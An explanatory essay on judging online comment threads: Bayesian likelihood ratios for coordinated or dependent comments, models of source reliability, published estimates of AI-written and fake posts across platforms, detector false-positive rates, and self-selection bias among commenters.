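| Comments, all agreeing | Each separately has a 25% chance of being planted | 25% chance that one operator wrote them all |
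|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 269 | 1.02 |
| 20 | over 72,000 | 1.0001 |

Any one comment is equally likely to be planted in both columns. When one operator may have written the whole run, the second comment slightly strengthens the evidence that takings fell, and each later comment weakens it. Honest commenters disagree with each other, so even if takings fell, twenty of them would all say so in only about one thread in 27,000, whereas the operator's comments are always unanimous. A reader who sees twenty out of twenty should be almost certain that the operator wrote them, and the operator would have written them whether or not takings fell.

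Reducing the chance of an operator to 1 per cent only delays the effect. The ratio rises to about 12.5 at three comments and then falls, until ten comments are weaker evidence than a single comment.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, applied the same arithmetic to police line-ups. They took their error rates from experiments with simulated crimes, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. They assumed that in a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out or the staff give hints, witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time regardless of guilt. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten justify less confidence than three. If one in a hundred is biased, a court that starts out 50 per cent confident of guilt can never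 reach 95 per cent, however many unanimous witnesses it hears.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted guilty. As Gunn and colleagues read the rule, the lack of a dissenter suggested that something in the defendant's favour had gone undiscovered.

Dissent has a similar value in a comment thread. Suppose that twelve of the twenty commenters say takings fell and eight say they held up. The operator in this example would not have written the eight, so the reader can rule the operator out and treat the comments as honest. The twelve then multiply the odds by 3 each and the eight halve them each time, for a ratio of about 2,000. That is far more than the unanimous thread was worth. (It would be too much for a real thread, where honest people also influence each other,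 and a competent operator would write a few dissenting comments.)

Unanimity is less suspicious when honest people would all say the same thing. If the lights went out across the town last night, nearly every commenter who mentions it will say so. With *a* raised to 0.95, twenty unanimous comments have a ratio of about 2. But the ratio can never exceed 4 for a reader who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that one operator wrote all the comments and would have done so whether or not the claim was true. This limit holds even if there are a thousand comments and honest people never err.

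Readers have much better reason to distrust a large number of agreeing comments than a single one. A 25 per cent suspicion lowers the likelihood ratio of one comment from 3 to 1.75, so the reader still learns something. The same suspicion about a whole run of twenty comments lowers their combined ratio from about 3.5 billion to about 1, so the reader learns almost nothing. Zero-trust reasoning is therefore nearly right about a long run of agreement that one person could have produced, but it is a poor guide to the first comment in the run.

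Two readers who both follow Bayes' rule can shift their beliefs in opposite directions after reading the same comments if they suspect different people. Say that five commenters report that takings fell and five report that they held up. One reader takes the first five for independent residents and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a cycling group wrote all of the second five. For this reader, the ten comments together favour the claim that takings fell by about 126 to 1. Another reader trusts the second five, suspects that the car-park company wrote the first five, and gets about 26 to 1 against the claim.

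*Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants received conflicting testimony from two groups. Their beliefs could move apart when they disagreed about which group's members were more independent. Madsen, Young and de Wit (2025), in *The perceived independence of information sources has a powerful impact on polarisation*, apply the finding to politics, where opponents often respond to the same information in radically different ways. Suspecting that comments are coordinated has a large effect on how much they should change a belief, so a reader needs a reason for the suspicion beyond disliking what the comments say.

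### Honest people who repeat each other

Comments can fail to be independent without any operator. Several people in the thread may have the ambulance figure from the same leaflet.

In *Experts*, a paper about how laypeople should choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them. Goldman proves this with the likelihood ratio. When a second person agrees with the first, the listener multiplies the first person's ratio by the chance that the second would agree if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the second would agree if it were false. For a follower who always agrees, this is 1 divided by 1, so the ratio stays the same. It also stays the same for a follower who repeats the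 guru 80 per cent of the time whether the claim is true or false, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1.

So a second person's agreement adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first person been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have reached the belief separately, as another eyewitness does, or may have listened to the first person's reasons and looked for flaws in them. A commenter who opened the council's study before repeating the ambulance figure therefore adds evidence, unlike one who shared the figure from the leaflet.

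In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (not the Tony Coady who wrote on Hume) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. He thinks its failure matters for rumours too. Jennifer Lackey also holds that dependent opinions can carry weight. Someone who copies a source may first have considered whether it was any good, and the copying then shows that they judged it to be.

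In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with a test that accommodates Lackey's case. He asks whether an observer who knew how the two people form their opinions could have predicted, before hearing the second, that they would agree. If the observer could have been certain of it, the two opinions count as one. If the second person might have judged the source unreliable and relied on a different one, their agreement adds some evidence.

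Barnett's main example is a logic exam. Beth is right five times in six, so an onlooker who sees only her answer should be about 83 per cent confident in it. If Chad is equally good and works alone, his agreement raises the onlooker's confidence to about 96 per cent. If he copies blindly, it stays at 83 per cent. Barnett also considers a case where Chad copies but has a 50 per cent chance of catching and correcting any mistake. By the same arithmetic, his agreement then raises the onlooker's confidence to about 91 per cent.

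The test also applies to people who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who sex chickens by watching how they strut, and one person, Dawn, who watches their heads instead. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should think the two about equally likely. The millions did not copy one another, but their agreement was predictable because they all used the same method without error. Forty residents who each judge the closure by the length of the queue at the same traffic lights are in much the same position.

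Agreement is stronger evidence than usual when it comes from people who tend to disagree. In Barnett's extreme example, Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake, so whatever they agree on is certain to be true. In the high-street thread, two reports of lost takings are better evidence if one comes from a campaigner for the closure and the other from a campaigner against it than if both come from the same side.

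### Judging a source by what it says

The calculations so far assume that the reader knows how reliable a commenter is before reading the comment. Often the comment is nearly all the reader has, so they must use it to judge both the claim and the commenter.

In the standard simple model, from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. In the terms used above, a is 1, b is 0, m is the chance that the source is a randomiser, and c is how often a randomiser would make this particular claim. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, an early statement of the approach, notes that if all the sources are randomisers, their reports don't change confidence, which is equivalent to a ratio of 1.

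In this model, a claim that seems unlikely can end up more credible than a likely one if several independent witnesses report it, a result Bovens and Hartmann discuss in a chapter called *Testimony* (2003). Suppose that each witness has an even chance of being a randomiser. A plausible claim starts at 50 per cent, and a randomiser would make it half the time. One report raises it to 75 per cent and two raise it to 90. An odd claim, such as that an escaped cow held up an ambulance on the second day of the trial, might start at 1 per cent, and a randomiser might make it once in a hundred reports. One report raises it only to about 50 per cent, but two raise it to 99, because two people are very unlikely to make up the same story by chance. These figures depend on the witnesses being unconnected. If both comments describe the cow in the same words, a single author is more likely than two independent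 witnesses.

The reader can also use the model to revise trust in the source. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who sees a distant acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. Anna thinks the claim is false, so it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less and, if she had thought the acquaintance reliable, to move slightly towards believing the claim. Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating.

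Two readers each think there is an even chance that the shoe-shop owner's account is reliable, and assume that an unreliable account, posting at random, would say half the time that takings on the high street fell. The first is already 90 per cent sure that they fell, and the second only 10 per cent. After reading the comment, both move towards the claim, the first to 96 per cent and the second to 25 per cent. But the first reader's trust in the account rises from 50 to 64 per cent, while the second's falls to 17 per cent, although neither has checked anything. If the account then posts about ambulance delays, on which neither reader has a view, the new comment has a likelihood ratio of 4.6 for the first reader and 1.4 for the second.

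People do reason like this. In the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants judged a source's reliability partly by how expected its claim was. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their opinions of sources, including sources that share a background, and also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

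Merdes and colleagues used simulations to examine whether people should reason like this. In each run, an agent received ten reports from one source about a single yes-or-no question. The researchers varied the source's accuracy, from always wrong to always right, and how often the answer was yes, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Some agents updated their trust in the source after every report using Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others used Erik Olsson's, which also allows for sources that systematically lie. A comparison agent kept its trust at 0.66 throughout.

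When the agents started with no information about the answer, those that revised their trust ended up about as accurate as the one that never did. None of them coped with a consistent liar, even under Olsson's model. They began with mild trust, so they believed the first few lies, and the later lies then agreed with what they believed. Starting out neutral doesn't solve this, because in Olsson's model an agent that is exactly neutral about a source learns nothing from it.

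Telling the agents how often the answer was yes improved their estimates of the source, but had less effect on how accurately they judged the question. When the answer was nearly always yes or nearly always no, they relied so heavily on that expectation that they almost ignored the reports. The order of the reports also affected the agents' final beliefs, which is hard to justify. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) calls earlier results of this kind "disastrous".

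The alternative is to compare a source's past claims with what happened. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this outcome-based updating and also identify conditions in which no strategy will help. Manufacturers can measure how reliable a pregnancy test is this way because they eventually find out who was pregnant. Goldman points out that laypeople can sometimes do the same with experts. Hardly anyone can check in advance a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone in the street there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. Similarly, if a commenter said in March that the roadworks would overrun until June, readers can check in June. An account created yesterday has no past claims to check, and Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can make up for a missing record.

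People who judge sources by agreement can get caught in a feedback loop if no outcomes correct their judgments. *A Bayesian Network Model of Political Belief Polarisation* describes how people attribute bias to sources they disagree with, give those sources less weight next time, and so move closer to their allies. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* attributes polarization to the combination of expectation-based updating and an allowance for systematically biased sources, and argues that even ideal reasoners can end up seriously divided on the same evidence. In a model described in Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026), filtering information by source quickly splits a population into two camps that disagree on almost everything, including unrelated topics. These results come from simulations, so they show that the loop can divide a population, but not how much of any actual division it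 explains.

### Where the numbers come from

No reader knows the share m, but for a single comment an average is enough. Someone who thinks m is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 can use 0.25 and will get the correct ratio of 1.75.

The average share of planted comments is not enough to judge a run of comments. In the table of agreeing comments, that average is 25 per cent in both columns, but at twenty comments one column is over 72,000 and the other is practically 1. The single-operator case is a thread in which m is either 0 or 1 and the reader doesn't know which. Readers therefore need to know how fakes cluster as well as how common they are, and a platform-wide figure measures only how common they are.

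The share also varies with the topic, and even between claims in one thread. An estimate for political posts during an election (the next section gives some real figures) does not apply to comments about a library ramp. The share of accounts that are bots is also the wrong number to put in the formula, because a few busy accounts can write most of the comments and many bots never mention the subject.

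Readers also learn about m from the comments themselves. Identical wording or a batch of accounts created on the same day can raise it, and these clues don't depend on whether the reader agrees with the claim. The claim itself is also a legitimate clue, but readers can easily count it twice. Suppose a reader thinks it only 10 per cent likely that takings fell, then sees a comment saying they did in a thread where half the comments are planted. The reader should put the chance that this comment is planted at about 81 per cent. The ratio of 1.33 already allows for that. If the reader now recalculates the ratio for the same comment with 0.81 as the value of m, it drops to 1.09, and the reader has discarded most of the evidence because they doubted the claim to begin with.

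## How much online discussion is fake, automated or AI-written

The calculations above need a value for m, the share of planted comments, but nobody has measured it for a local newspaper's comment section. Researchers and companies have measured related shares, and their results range from about 1 per cent to more than half, mostly because they counted different things.

### What the figures count

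At the low end, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) reports that the share of AI-written text in long Reddit comments peaked at 1.28 per cent in r/politics, a large forum for American political argument. At the high end, Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, reported in January 2026 that 53.7 per cent of long LinkedIn posts were "likely AI". The trade site PPC Land gives the sample as 3,368 posts from 99 influential profiles. Both figures could be right, because a stranger arguing about politics and a consultant publishing an essay under their own name have different reasons to use a chatbot.

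Neither figure is a share of fake comments, because sincere people use chatbots too and people can write fakes by hand.

Bots' share of accounts also differs from their share of posts. Twitter used to report that false or spam accounts were below 5 per cent of its "monetizable daily active users", a disclosure that *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) cites. If 5 per cent of accounts are bots, they write about a third of the posts when each posts ten times as often as a person, but only about half a per cent when each posts a tenth as often. The web-analytics firm Similarweb estimated in 2022 that bots were fewer than 5 per cent of Twitter's users but wrote 21 to 29 per cent of its American content.

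Longer posts are also more likely to be flagged as AI-generated. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) examines posts that users of a browser extension saw while scrolling. The extension's detector classified 13.8 per cent of all items as AI-generated, but 25.7 per cent of those over 250 words. It skipped items under 50 words, so it would have missed many comments under newspaper articles.

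Some figures come from unusually busy periods. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports that up to one in four replies on X about Georgia's race for governor came from inauthentic accounts, in periods that included debate week. Other figures describe only the posts that a platform's software selected for people's feeds. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports figures of this kind from another browser extension.

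Other figures don't measure comments. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counted web pages. The security company Imperva's widely repeated figure of about half is the automated share of web traffic, which includes crawlers that never post anything.

| Figure | Unit | Method | Date | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28% at most | Long comments in r/politics, in the highest month | AI detector, strict threshold | September 2023 | La Cava and colleagues |
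| 1.9% | Reddit replies of over 50 words, seen by extension users | Pangram's AI detector | April to July 2026 | Spero |
| Under 5% | Daily active Twitter accounts | Company's own review | Before the 2022 sale | Twitter |
| About 24% | Web pages with AI-written or AI-edited text | Two AI detectors, corrected for error | August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues |
| Up to 25% | Replies on X about one election, in some periods | Company's classification of accounts | 2026 campaign | Cyabra, reported by WSB-TV |
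| 42% | LinkedIn posts seen by extension users | GPTZero's AI detector | July to October 2026 | Cui |
| 53.7% | Long LinkedIn posts from 99 influential profiles | Originality.ai's AI detector | January 2026 | Originality.ai, reported by PPC Land |

### Long comments on Reddit

La Cava and colleagues picked 51 of the 1,000 Reddit communities with the most subscribers and sorted them into five kinds: information, support, discussion, identity and chit-chat. They collected 38 million comments from January 2022 to December 2024. Detectors work better on long texts, so they kept only the 9 million comments with at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

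The researchers used a detector called Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how closely a text's word choices match those a small language model predicts. Machine-written text tends to match the predictions more closely than human text does. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99 per cent.

The share peaked at 8.46 per cent in r/teenagers, 7.69 in r/malefashionadvice, 6.33 in r/askscience and 3.13 in r/funny. Among the five discussion forums, the highest peak was 1.28 per cent, in r/politics. The share was also very low in forums about suicide and mental health. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who go online to argue want to express their views in their own words. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask users about this.

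About 2 per cent of active users produced all of the AI text, and it typically made up around a fifth of what those users posted. So a reader who finds one AI-written comment has some reason to expect more from the same account, but not from other accounts in the thread.

How accurate is the 1.28 per cent? La Cava and colleagues call their estimates very conservative, and lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 per cent doubled them. On the other hand, the detector flagged comments in r/teenagers months before ChatGPT existed. The researchers inspected some of these, found unpunctuated and repetitive text, and attributed it to older text generators. Bored teenagers could have typed the same thing, so some of these may be false positives, meaning human comments that the tool wrongly flagged. In the other communities the first measurable rise came in November 2022, which suggests that the strict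 threshold kept most such errors out. (The researchers link that rise to the release of ChatGPT, but it came out on the last day of the month, so the timing is less neat than it sounds.)

AI text may make up a slightly larger share of what readers see than of what is posted. The researchers compared votes on AI and human comments in 102 combinations of community and month. AI comments scored reliably higher in 25 and reliably lower in one, and the rest showed no reliable difference. Two of the 25 were r/politics in August and October 2024, shortly before the presidential election. The comparison didn't account for topic or the author's existing popularity.

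This evidence is now out of date, because the chatbots of 2022 to 2024 wrote less like people than current ones do. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026) extends the record to November 2025. To find out whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in human ones, Ibrahim and Zaki compared advice communities such as r/legaladvice with hobby communities such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is less useful, before ChatGPT and in 2024–25. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. They found no such extra rise in the 223,775 comments they scored.

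This is less reassuring than it seems, because an equal rise in both kinds of community would cancel out, and the study gives no absolute share for either. Ibrahim and Zaki also found that their detectors performed poorly on comments. They had four language models write replies to real Reddit posts and measured how often a detector scored an AI reply above a human one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Fast-DetectGPT scored 79 per cent on replies by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but only 55 per cent on those by GLM-5.2, from 2026. A second detector, Binoculars, scored 94 and 70 per cent. If detected AI text stops rising, people may have lost interest in posting it, or newer models may be harder to detect.

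Averages also hide large differences between communities on the same platform. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, tracked 56 words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", through 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. Use of the words rose about 14 per cent above its earlier trend. On the third of sites where people edited answers least, it rose about 29 per cent relative to comparable ordinary words, and on the most edited third it didn't change. (These are rises in the use of certain words. They do not mean that chatbots wrote 14 or 29 per cent of the answers.)

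The web as a whole has changed faster. In their October 2026 paper, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages that crawlers had saved between 2019 and August 2026. By the end of that period, about 24 per cent contained AI-written or AI-edited text, and the share had been growing by 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6 per cent on the few hundred best-connected domains and 27.5 per cent on the least connected, which include the sites of dog walkers, hair salons and roofing firms.

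The 24 per cent figure counts pages where AI helped with the text, such as a roofer's list of services that a chatbot tidied up. It doesn't mean that a quarter of comments are AI-written. The roofer has a page to fill and would probably rather not write it, whereas someone who comments on a street closure usually already has a sentence or two they want to say.

### What a 2 per cent error does to a 1 per cent share

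Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 comments, or 1 per cent. A detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 human comments, which is 198. It has then flagged 288 comments, more than two-thirds of them written by people. A researcher who counts the flags would report that 2.9 per cent of comments are AI-written, nearly three times the true figure.

The researcher can correct for this with a simple formula:

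true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

With the right error rates, this correction turns 2.9 per cent back into 1 per cent. But when AI text is rare, the result depends mostly on the assumed false-positive rate. If the real rate is 2 per cent, assuming 1 per cent gives a corrected share of 2.1 per cent, and assuming 3 per cent gives a share below zero.

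If AI wrote 40 per cent of the posts on a platform, the same detector would flag 37.2 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. So the high figures for LinkedIn are less vulnerable to this kind of error than the low figures for comment sections.

Real false-positive rates can be much higher than 2 per cent. In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on comments from 2019, when hardly anyone had software that could have written them, so nearly every flag was a mistake. Two of the tools, tuned to a 1 per cent error rate on standard test texts, flagged between 11 and 21 per cent of comments from political forums and news channels. Binoculars flagged 15.2 per cent of comments in a forum for Democrats in 2019 and 15.1 per cent in 2024. Without the 2019 figure, the 2024 result could be misread as evidence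 that AI was writing one comment in seven.

One detection tool, Ghostbuster, wrongly flagged 17 to 21 per cent of comments on the YouTube channels of three news networks as AI-written. For comments about LGBTQ people on those channels, the rate was 27 to 30 per cent.

Commercial detectors seem to be better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three on texts of known origin. Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. This largely held for passages under 50 words, where the other two were less consistent. Dutta and colleagues didn't audit any of these three products, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But the tools they audited had also looked accurate on their test texts, so a good score on one kind of writing does not guarantee the same on another.

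The best safeguard is to run the detector on old text of the same kind and see what it flags. Visokay and colleagues did this with web pages from before 2022. An estimate for comment sections would need old comments from those same sections.

### Figures from companies that sell detection

Spero runs Pangram Labs, which sells the detector used to produce the figures. The company launched its browser extension in April 2026 and asked users for permission to share what it scanned. By July it had collected about a million posts from five platforms this way. *Scrolling through ghosts* comes from GPTZero, which has a similar extension and has scanned 43 million posts since February. Both companies benefit commercially if people worry about AI text.

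In its marketing, GPTZero presents a share of the texts it has scanned as a share of the whole internet. Its *AI Vision* product page says that "14.4% of the internet is AI", but the figure comes from 428,890 of the 2,978,668 texts in its running tally of scans. The page also has a clock that counts down to the day the figure reaches 100 per cent, assuming that current growth rates continue.

The people who install these extensions are not typical readers. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), a Bloomberg report on GPTZero's data, begins with a software engineer who uses the tool to decide which posts to skip. They may also use LinkedIn more than most people do. A third of the items in Pangram's data and 62 per cent of the AI text came from LinkedIn, so the overall figure of 13.8 per cent largely reflects where Pangram's users spend their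 time.

The breakdowns by platform are more useful. Pangram classified 98.1 per cent of Reddit replies as human, compared with 88.4 per cent of the posts that start a thread. When Spero compared items of similar length, starting posts were still about five times as likely as replies to be AI-written. The overall AI share was 4.4 per cent on Reddit and 10 per cent on X. Cui reports about 5 per cent for Reddit, 13 per cent for X, 5 per cent for YouTube and 25 per cent for Facebook. The similar results from two rival companies are somewhat reassuring, although both relied on people who had chosen to install a detector.

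The Reddit figure for replies depends heavily on Pangram's accuracy. If its false-positive rate were 2 per cent, mistakes alone could account for all the replies it did not judge human. The company says the rate is 0.01 per cent, and Jabarian and Imas's tests give some independent support for a very low rate.

LinkedIn also shows that a high share of AI-written text is weak evidence of manipulation. It has the most AI text of the platforms in either data set, but most of its users post under their own names about their own jobs, and the site offers a button that rewrites their drafts. A post written with AI can still come from the person it claims to come from.

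Cyabra, the company behind the Georgia figure, sells a different service, detecting manipulation. It classed accounts, not texts, as inauthentic, and said that hundreds showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other. It didn't establish who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates. WSB-TV reports the one-in-four figure as a maximum, so it can't be applied to the whole campaign. Without an independent check on how often Cyabra mistakes excitable partisans for fakes, a reader should treat the figure as a reason to look further at that conversation.

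### The dispute over counting bots

Researchers were trying to count bots well before chatbots could write convincing comments. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) reported that nobody knew how many there were and that estimates "vary wildly". A 2017 study by Varol and colleagues estimated that 9 to 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were bots, a figure that *Social Bots* (2023) still cites.

Many later studies relied on Botometer, a tool that scores how automated a Twitter account looks. Researchers choose the score above which an account counts as a bot, and a lower cut-off produces a higher count. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) examined 5,493 active accounts that had copied misinformation in India and required two of the tool's scores to exceed 0.9. Only 44, or 0.8 per cent, qualified.

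*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". According to the paper, studies of the prevalence or influence of bots had merely collected false positives, and hundreds of thousands of real people had been labelled as bots. It recommends ignoring any claim about bots that comes without a list of the accounts for others to check.

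In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2025) accept that biased methods and hyped results plague the field and have led to findings that seem impossible to reconcile. They also set out to refute fallacious arguments by both its supporters and its opponents. They are not neutral, since two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped to develop Botometer. Still, Cresci and colleagues are right that unreliable counts don't show that bots are absent. A detector with many false positives makes a prevalence figure unreliable, as the calculation above shows, but the true figure could still be high or low.

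It is reasonable to ask anyone who publishes a number to list the accounts behind it. But readers go too far if they reject every estimate that comes without a list, because an estimate can be sound even when researchers withhold names for privacy.

Many bots are open about being automated, so even a perfect count of bots would not measure how many accounts are fake. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. Most were openly automated and did things like enforce forum rules or supply information about anime. AutoModerator, an official bot, has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015, mostly as part of routine moderation. Counting those would make Reddit's share of automated comments look alarming. Sun and colleagues warn that their list probably misses covert bots, which tend to disappear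 before enough users have voted on them.

### What the platforms report

Platforms can see data that outsiders can't, such as phone numbers and IP addresses. But they also have reasons to report few fakes, because advertisers want to pay for human attention.

Twitter based its 5 per cent estimate on staff reviews of thousands of randomly chosen accounts. The estimate was weak because it covered only "monetizable" users, meaning those who opened Twitter in a way that could show them advertisements. It could miss software that posted through Twitter's programming interface without opening the app or the website, though such accounts could still fill a thread with replies. Elon Musk disputed the figure during his purchase of the company in 2022, but the sale went ahead without any public audit that settled it.

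Facebook publishes both the number of fake accounts it disables and an estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake, and people often confuse the two. In the first quarter of 2019 it disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts, nearly as many as it had monthly users. It caught most of them within minutes of registration, before they could post much, and estimated that about 5 per cent of the accounts still active were fake. Its parent company, Meta, put that share at about 3 per cent for the first quarter of 2025. The number of disabled accounts measures how often people try to create fake ones. Only the estimated share is relevant to who is in a conversation, and neither figure measures the share of comments that come from fake accounts.

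In November 2025, X began showing the country where each account was based. Within hours, users and reporters found popular accounts that posed as American patriots but were labelled as based outside the United States. One called MAGA Nation, with nearly 400,000 followers, was apparently in Eastern Europe, and others were in Nigeria, Bangladesh and Thailand. Many of these accounts could earn money from X's payments to popular posters, which gives their owners a financial motive unrelated to any government.

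The labels were sometimes wrong. Travel and virtual private networks (services that make a user appear to be elsewhere) can cause errors, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, acknowledged "rough edges" at the launch. A label that correctly places an account in Lagos doesn't show that its owner is insincere, but it is a serious reason to doubt the account if the profile says Texas.

The episode showed that some large political accounts misrepresented their location, but not how many, because people looked for embarrassing examples and shared the ones they found. To estimate the number, someone would have to check the labels on a random sample of accounts that claim to be American.

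### Fakes that investigators proved

In two cases the evidence did not depend on a detector. The first is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The commission received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them, about four in five, were fake.

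Investigators, who could obtain company records and question those involved, traced about 8.5 million comments to a campaign for repeal funded by the broadband industry. The campaign hired firms to persuade people to add their names in return for gift cards and similar rewards. Most of these firms made up the consent, and some took names and addresses from old marketing lists or stolen data. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old college student also used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

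The fake comments on net neutrality did not require a modern language model. In November 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao showed from the wording alone that at least 1.3 million comments for repeal came from a template that swapped in synonyms. These were less than a tenth of the fake comments eventually identified. Text analysis can miss most of a fraud when the people behind it have copied real names and ordinary sentences.

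The second case comes from emails leaked in 2014 from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument*, found nearly 44,000 posts in them that officials had written or commissioned while posing as ordinary citizens. Nearly all the writers the researchers could identify worked for government offices, which contradicted the usual belief that the state paid freelancers 50 cents a post.

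From this district, King and colleagues estimated that officials across China fabricated about 448 million posts a year. Just over half appeared on government websites. The other 212 million or so made up roughly a quarter of one per cent of the about 80 billion posts on commercial social media. The national total is extrapolated from one district, so it could be far from the true figure. To check that the practice existed elsewhere, the researchers messaged suspected posters in other places and asked them about it. More than half of those who replied admitted it, similar to the share among known posters in Zhanggong.

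Most of the posts praised the country or its revolutionary history, and hardly any argued with critics. They came in bursts when officials feared protest. A reader of commercial platforms would have seen very few of them on an average day but might have seen many during a burst.

The fakes were heavily clustered in both cases. Two operations supplied more than 16 million of the 22 million net neutrality comments, while the many smaller consultations that agencies hold each year attract no automated comments. Almost none of the text in either case was AI-written in today's sense, so a modern detector could correctly have reported an AI-written share near zero.

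### Ranges by setting

The table gives the ranges this evidence supports. The figures for AI text cover late 2025 and 2026 and come mostly from the two companies' extensions.

| Setting | AI-written text | Fake or planted |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit replies of over 50 words | About 2%, perhaps up to 5% | No good estimate |
| Posts that start a thread on Reddit, and posts on X | About 10 to 13% | No good estimate |
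| LinkedIn posts | About 40% | No good estimate |
| Web pages | 23 to 24%, including edited text | Not measured |
| Active accounts on Facebook, and on Twitter before 2022 | Not measured | 3 to 5%, by the companies' own count |
| Ordinary posts on Chinese commercial platforms in 2013 | Close to zero | Under 1% from government staff |
| A public consultation with a lot of money at stake | Close to zero in 2017 | Up to about 80% |
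| Comments under newspaper articles | No good estimate | No good estimate |

The figures for AI-written replies could be too low if current models get past the detectors, as Ibrahim and Zaki's test of GLM-5.2 suggests some do. They could also be too high if the detectors mistake casual human writing for AI more often than their makers say.

The second column of results is nearly empty because outsiders can't see who paid for a comment. A person paid to post by hand leaves none of the traces that bot detectors rely on, and neither does a council employee who praises the closure from a home computer. Private groups on WhatsApp and Telegram are even harder to study, since researchers can't draw a random sample of conversations they aren't in. The largest gap is short comments, which make up much of what people write under a news story. Most of these studies exclude them because detectors can't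 classify them reliably.

If local newspaper readers behave like Reddit users and write at similar length, the Reddit figures would suggest that one or two of the forty comments about the high street contain AI-written text. Surveys of other platforms can't show how likely it is that someone, such as the car-park company, paid for comments. That depends on whether they stand to gain enough from this particular decision.

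## What a comment section shows about public opinion

Nearly all of the forty comments under the high-street article are against the closure, and several commenters wrote that nobody in the town wants it. A polling company would ask randomly chosen residents, whether or not they cared about the street. Commenters decide for themselves whether to take part, so a comment section is a poor sample of public opinion even if every commenter is a real resident writing sincerely.

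### Who bothers to comment

Suppose that 1,000 people read the article and 200 of them oppose the closure. People with a grievance are often keener to write, so suppose also that 5 per cent of opponents comment, compared with 1 per cent of other readers. If each commenter posts once, there are ten comments from opponents and eight from everyone else. Opponents have then written about 56 per cent of the comments, so they look like a majority even though they are a fifth of the readers and nobody has manipulated the discussion.

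More generally, if a share p of readers are opposed, and opponents are k times as likely to comment as everyone else, the opponents' share of the comments is:

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

| How likely opponents are to comment, compared with others (k) | 20% of readers opposed | 50% opposed | 80% opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as likely | 5% | 17% | 44% |
| Equally likely | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 times | 56% | 83% | 95% |
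| 10 times | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| 36 times | 90% | 97% | 99% |

In the formula, opponents' share of the comments doesn't depend on the number of readers. If 100,000 people had read the article, there would be 1,800 comments and opponents would still have written 56 per cent of them. A longer thread makes flukes less likely but doesn't reduce the bias.

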